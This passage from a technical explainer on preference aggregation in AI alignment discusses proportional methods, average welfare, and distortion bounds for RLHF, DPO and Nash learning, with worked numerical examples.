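Proportionality is incompatible with Condorcet consistency, which would give blue all the probability and red's supporters nothing. To let developers choose a compromise between the two, Kim and colleagues multiply each $u_i$ by $e^{\kappa u_i}$ before rescaling. (They write $\kappa$ as $\beta$, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty.) At $\kappa = 10$, blue's probability rises from 60% to 92%. As $\kappa$ grows without limit, the response with the best worst result gets all the probability, and that response is the Condorcet winner whenever one exists.

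The method also loses invariance to exact copies. If we add a copy of red to the colour example, each copy has a limit of 0.4, so together they get 57% and blue drops to 43%. Two phrasings of the minority's answer would then together be more likely than the majority's answer. For a language model, developers would first have to group responses that have the same meaning.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. RLHF and Nash learning won about 78% and 77% of comparisons against randomly chosen films, but both gave some people's favourite film zero probability. The proportional method won 60%, and the worst-served group's favourite got 49% of its proportional share. Groups that misreported their preferences gained an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under Nash learning and 0.09 under the proportional method with $\kappa = 1$.

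They also trained Qwen2.5, a 3-billion-parameter language model. On questions about ten colours with 1,000 simulated annotators, the proportional method won 62% of comparisons against the original model, and DPO won 86%. The worst-served group's favourite got 9% of its share with the proportional method and almost nothing with DPO. The difference was less clear on 52,000 general instructions, where GPT-4.1 supplied the comparisons and grouped the responses by style or level of expertise. For style, the worst-served group got 50% of its share with the proportional method and 38% with DPO, but for expertise the figures were 14% and 13%. The researchers attribute the weaker pattern mainly to errors in GPT-4.1's grouping, and they call measuring proportionality in language models an open problem.

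## Comparing the rules by average welfare

Axioms test how a rule treats people's rankings. Another way to judge a rule is by how much annotators benefit, on average, from the responses it selects. Comparisons are poor evidence of that benefit because they don't record how strongly people feel, as the Pell Grant example showed.

Suppose a response makes 80% of annotators better off by 1 unit than an alternative would, and the other 20% worse off by 10 units. The average effect is $0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 10 = -1.2$ units. If all annotators pick the response that is better for them, the harmful response still wins 80% of comparisons, so the fit ranks it first.

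### Ratings instead of comparisons

Siththaranjan and colleagues compare preference training with least-squares regression on ratings. If annotators rate each response and developers choose the rewards that minimise the average squared error, each response's reward is its average rating. In the example, the harmful response would score 1.2 below the alternative, as it should. However, this works only if annotators use the same scale, so that a 7 from one person means as much as a 7 from another. Annotators also have an incentive to exaggerate their ratings, as Maskin warned.

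Borda scores can still sometimes rank responses by average utility. One condition, given in an earlier section, is that people's utilities vary around each response's average independently and in the same way for every response. The proof also requires that a person's deviations from the averages of two responses can be nearly equal, so that even a small lead in average utility affects the share of wins. The 80–20 example breaks the first condition because people disagree about the value of one response relative to a fixed alternative.

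The orders also match if every annotator's utilities are evenly spaced over the same range. The Borda score is an average percentile, and with even spacing, a response's percentile rises linearly with its utility. If most responses are middling and a few are very good or very bad, percentile changes little with utility at the extremes, and the two orders can differ.

Borda can fail to rank the response with the highest average utility first, even when majorities favour the response with the higher average utility in every pair. This happened in the earlier example where 60% of annotators valued one response at 10. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons, even with unlimited data.

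### What a share of wins can't reveal

People who are nearly indifferent between two responses may pick either one, while people with a strong preference choose more consistently. Inconsistent answers therefore contain some information about how strongly people feel.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, build on this idea. They give each annotator a utility $u$ between 0 and 1 for every response, and assume that the annotator prefers $a$ to $b$ with probability

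$$\sigma\big(\eta\,(u(a) - u(b))\big).$$

Here $\eta$ measures how sharply choices respond to utility (unrelated to the earlier uses of the symbol). At $\eta = 0$ every choice is a coin toss, and when $\eta$ is very high people almost always pick the response they value more. If someone picks the worst possible response over the best possible one 1% of the time, $\eta$ is $\ln 99$, or about 4.6.

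If 10 units in the 80–20 example equal 1, the majority values the harmful response at 0.1 and the alternative at 0, while the minority values them at 0 and 1. At $\eta = 4.6$, the majority picks the harmful response 61% of the time and the minority picks it 1% of the time. The harmful response wins 49.2% of comparisons, so the fit correctly ranks it second. Once $\eta$ exceeds about 5, the majority picks the harmful response often enough for it to win again.

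Using inconsistency this way assumes that $\eta$ is the same for everyone. If it varied, a careless annotator with strong feelings would look just like a careful one with weak feelings.

If the probability of choosing a response rose linearly with the utility gap, we could calculate the average gap exactly from the share of wins. But the logistic curve flattens out, so a gap ten times as large has less than ten times the effect. Halpern and colleagues point out that with any nonlinear link, two populations can produce the same share of wins but different average utilities, even when there are only two responses. The table gives an example with $\eta = 4.6$.

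| Annotators | Value of X | Value of Y | Chance of picking X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 11 | 1 | 0 | 99% |
| 10 in 11 | 0 | 0.043 | 45.1% |

X wins exactly half of the comparisons, but its average utility is 0.091, while Y's is 0.039. If everyone's utilities for X and Y were swapped, the comparisons would still split evenly, but Y would be the better response. If each annotator answers only once, no amount of data can distinguish the original population from the swapped one.

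### Distortion

Since the best response can't always be identified, Gölz and colleagues ask how much average utility a method can lose. They define its *distortion* as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations and with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best average utility, and a distortion of 2 means it may achieve only half of that.

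This ratio depends on what counts as zero. If every response were worth at least 0.5 to everyone, no method could have a distortion above 2.

The results use the quantity

$$R = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1 + e^{-\eta}}{1 - e^{-\eta}},$$

which is close to $\eta/2$ when $\eta$ is large. Without a KL penalty, and with one comparison per annotator, no rule can guarantee a distortion below $R$ when there are many responses. Nash learning, which then selects a maximal lottery, achieves exactly $R$. The Borda winner, which standard training selects, has a distortion of at most $R^2$, and its worst case is at least about $\eta$ when $\eta$ is large. The table gives the values from the exact formulas.

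| $\eta$ | Chance of picking the worst response over the best | Nash learning | Borda winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | between 1.45 and 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | between 3.15 and 5.50 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | between 8.03 and 25.0 |

Gölz and colleagues call 2.34 a reasonable worst-case guarantee. None of these bounds depends on the number of responses. In the older theory, where voters always pick the option they value more, the distortion of even the best randomised rule grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of options, and Borda's is infinite. Noise in the labels, which developers usually try to remove, makes the better guarantees possible.

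### Where the bounds come from

The lower bound for all rules extends the example of X and Y to many responses, one valued like X and the rest like Y. Every pair splits evenly, so no rule can do better than picking a response at random. This gives a ratio of 2.06 with ten responses and 2.31 with 100. The ratio approaches $R$ as the number of responses grows and the majority's preference becomes weaker.

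If each annotator answers several questions, an unusual rule might identify X from patterns in one person's answers. The bound still applies to any rule under which a response that loses every majority contest has at most a 1/n chance of being chosen, where n is the number of responses. Both Borda and maximal lotteries meet this condition.

The upper bounds come from replacing the logistic curve with straight lines. For positive utility gaps, the curve lies below its tangent at zero. For negative gaps, it lies below the line joining its values at −1 and 0. Averaging over annotators gives

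$$P(x \succ y) - \frac{1}{2} \;\le\; \frac{\eta}{4}\left(U(x) - \frac{U(y)}{R}\right),$$

where $U$ is average utility. If $x$ wins at least half of its comparisons with $y$, the left side is not negative, so $U(x)$ must be at least $U(y)/R$. A maximal lottery at least breaks even against every response, including the one with the highest average utility, so its distortion is at most $R$.

The argument for Borda uses the inequality twice. The Borda winner's score is at least one half, so its average utility is at least $1/R$ times that of the sampled responses. Comparing its score with the best response's score then introduces another factor of $R$.

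The same inequality also bounds the distortion of Copeland, which Gölz and colleagues do not analyse. A Copeland winner either beats or ties with the best response, or beats or ties with another response that beats or ties with the best one. Its distortion is therefore also at most $R^2$, provided the majority labels reflect the whole population.

### A bad case for Borda

The following population, adapted from the paper's proof, shows how Borda can do worse than $R$. Again, $\eta$ is 4.6.

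| Share of annotators | Value of $a$ | Value of $b$ | Value of $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.45% | 0.57 | 1 | 0 |
| 8.07% | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 81.48% | 0 | 0 | 0.051 |

Response $a$ has an average utility of 0.140, about three times $c$'s 0.046, and beats $c$ by 54% to 46%. But $a$ ties with $b$, while $c$ beats $b$ by about 50.1% to 49.9%. If $b$ makes up 99% of the sampled responses and the others share the rest equally, almost every comparison that affects the Borda scores is against $b$, so $c$ ranks first.

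The population is artificial, and a sample with a more even mix would put $a$ first. The bounds describe the worst case rather than the typical one. Halpern and colleagues cite a 2026 follow-up by Kazusato Oko and colleagues whose subtitle describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner", so the conclusion about standard training may not be final.

### How the KL penalty changes the result

When training includes a KL penalty, the fair comparison is with the best policy that is as close to the base policy as the trained policy is. Against this benchmark, the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with $\eta$. DPO has the same problem because it produces the same policy in this setting.

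Suppose $\eta$ is 4.6 and there are two groups of annotators:

| Share of annotators | Value of $a$ | Value of $b$ | Value of $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 96% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |

The average utilities are 0.96 for $c$, 0.19 for $a$ and 0.04 for $b$. Response $a$ beats $b$ in 69% of comparisons, but $b$ beats $c$ slightly more often than $a$ does (4.9% versus 4.4%). If 98% of the sampled responses are $c$, 1% are $a$ and 1% are $b$, the fitted rewards rank $c$ first, $b$ second and $a$ last.

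Without a penalty, the mistake about $a$ and $b$ does no harm because the policy always produces $c$. But suppose the base policy almost never produces $c$ and splits the remaining probability between $a$ and $b$. A penalty can then keep $c$ rare while still letting the policy shift probability from $a$ to $b$. The policy ends up producing $b$, which has about a fifth of the average utility of $a$.

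As $\eta$ rises, the group that loves $b$ can shrink exponentially and still keep $b$ ahead of $a$, while $a$'s value to the majority only has to fall in proportion to $1/\eta$. At $\eta = 10$, the utilities in the paper's construction differ by a factor of about 220. Without the penalty, the Borda winner's distortion could not exceed 25.

In the example, $c$ dominates the comparison data but hardly ever appears in the base policy's output. Developers often sample responses from the base policy, which would prevent this mismatch. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad standard training can be in that case. They know only that its worst case is still at least about $\eta$.

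Nash learning keeps its guarantee of $R$ for any base policy and any strength of penalty. Its opponent in the training game can be any policy equally close to the base policy, including the one with the highest average utility. The guarantee is not very informative when the penalty is very strong, because every policy in the comparison is then nearly the same as the base policy.

### Choosing which pairs to compare

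The results so far for standard training assume that developers draw the two responses in each pair independently. If developers can favour particular pairs, the distortion of standard training has no upper limit at any $\eta$, even without a KL penalty.

The proof uses three equally large groups and a long chain of responses. Everyone values the first response at 1/3. The next response is worth nothing to one group and, at $\eta = 4.6$, about 0.49 to each of the other two. Its average utility is slightly lower, 0.326 instead of 0.333, but it wins 50.7% of comparisons with the first response because the moderate gains of two groups affect the choices more than the larger loss of the third. Each further step takes all the utility from whichever group has the most and gives each of the other groups a little less than half of it. The average falls to 0.308 and then 0.270 over the next two steps,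 and eventually approaches zero.

If developers compare almost only neighbouring responses, the fitted rewards rise along the chain, and training selects the last response. An earlier section described a similar chain of comparisons that reversed a unanimous preference. Nash learning still guarantees $R$, as long as developers compare every pair often enough to learn its true win rate.

The same problem could affect leaderboards. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' comparisons, and it samples new and highly ranked models more often. Gölz and colleagues warn that its ranking may therefore not reflect average usefulness, but they do not measure the effect.

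### Asking annotators for more information

The average is only one way to combine people's utilities. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half of the annotators and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but *Nash welfare*, the product of people's utilities, is higher for the first response (4 versus 3 with two people). Single comparisons don't provide enough information to make this choice, because the result is 50–50 both when everyone is indifferent between two responses and when the population is evenly split between strong opposing preferences.

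Under certain assumptions, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to identify the distribution of annotator types, and developers could then optimise Nash welfare or any other welfare function. Halpern and colleagues' survey describes two papers that assume each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. Keertana Chidambaram and colleagues also assume logistic noise in people's choices, while Luise Ge and colleagues assume that people always choose the response they value more. The result also requires further structural conditions, which the survey calls mild.

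The extra assumptions matter. In the earlier case, one response is valued like X and all the others like Y. Suppose a second population has these values reversed. X has the highest average utility in the original population and the lowest in the reversed one, yet every pair splits evenly in both. If an annotator compares X with two other responses and the noise in the two answers is independent, X wins both comparisons 27.4% of the time in either population, while one of the other responses would win both 25% of the time. Two comparisons are therefore enough to detect that people disagree about X, but not to tell whether it is the best response or the worst. With three comparisons, X wins all of them 17.2% of the time in the original population and 15.0% in the reversed one.

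Developers can also ask annotators to choose the best of three responses. Yeshwanth Cherapanamjeri and colleagues show that, in a model where choices come from hidden utilities, these choices identify nearly everything about a population, again under structural conditions. If annotators in the example choose each response with probability proportional to $e^{\eta u}$, they pick X over two others 35.4% of the time in the original population and 34.4% in the reversed one. A single best-of-three question can therefore distinguish populations that two pairwise comparisons can't, although detecting so small a difference would take thousands of answers.

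To avoid asking annotators extra questions, two 2026 papers by Federico Echenique and colleagues use the time an annotator takes to answer as evidence of how strongly they feel. This requires a model of how decision time depends on the utility gap. For long responses, developers would also have to separate deciding time from reading time.
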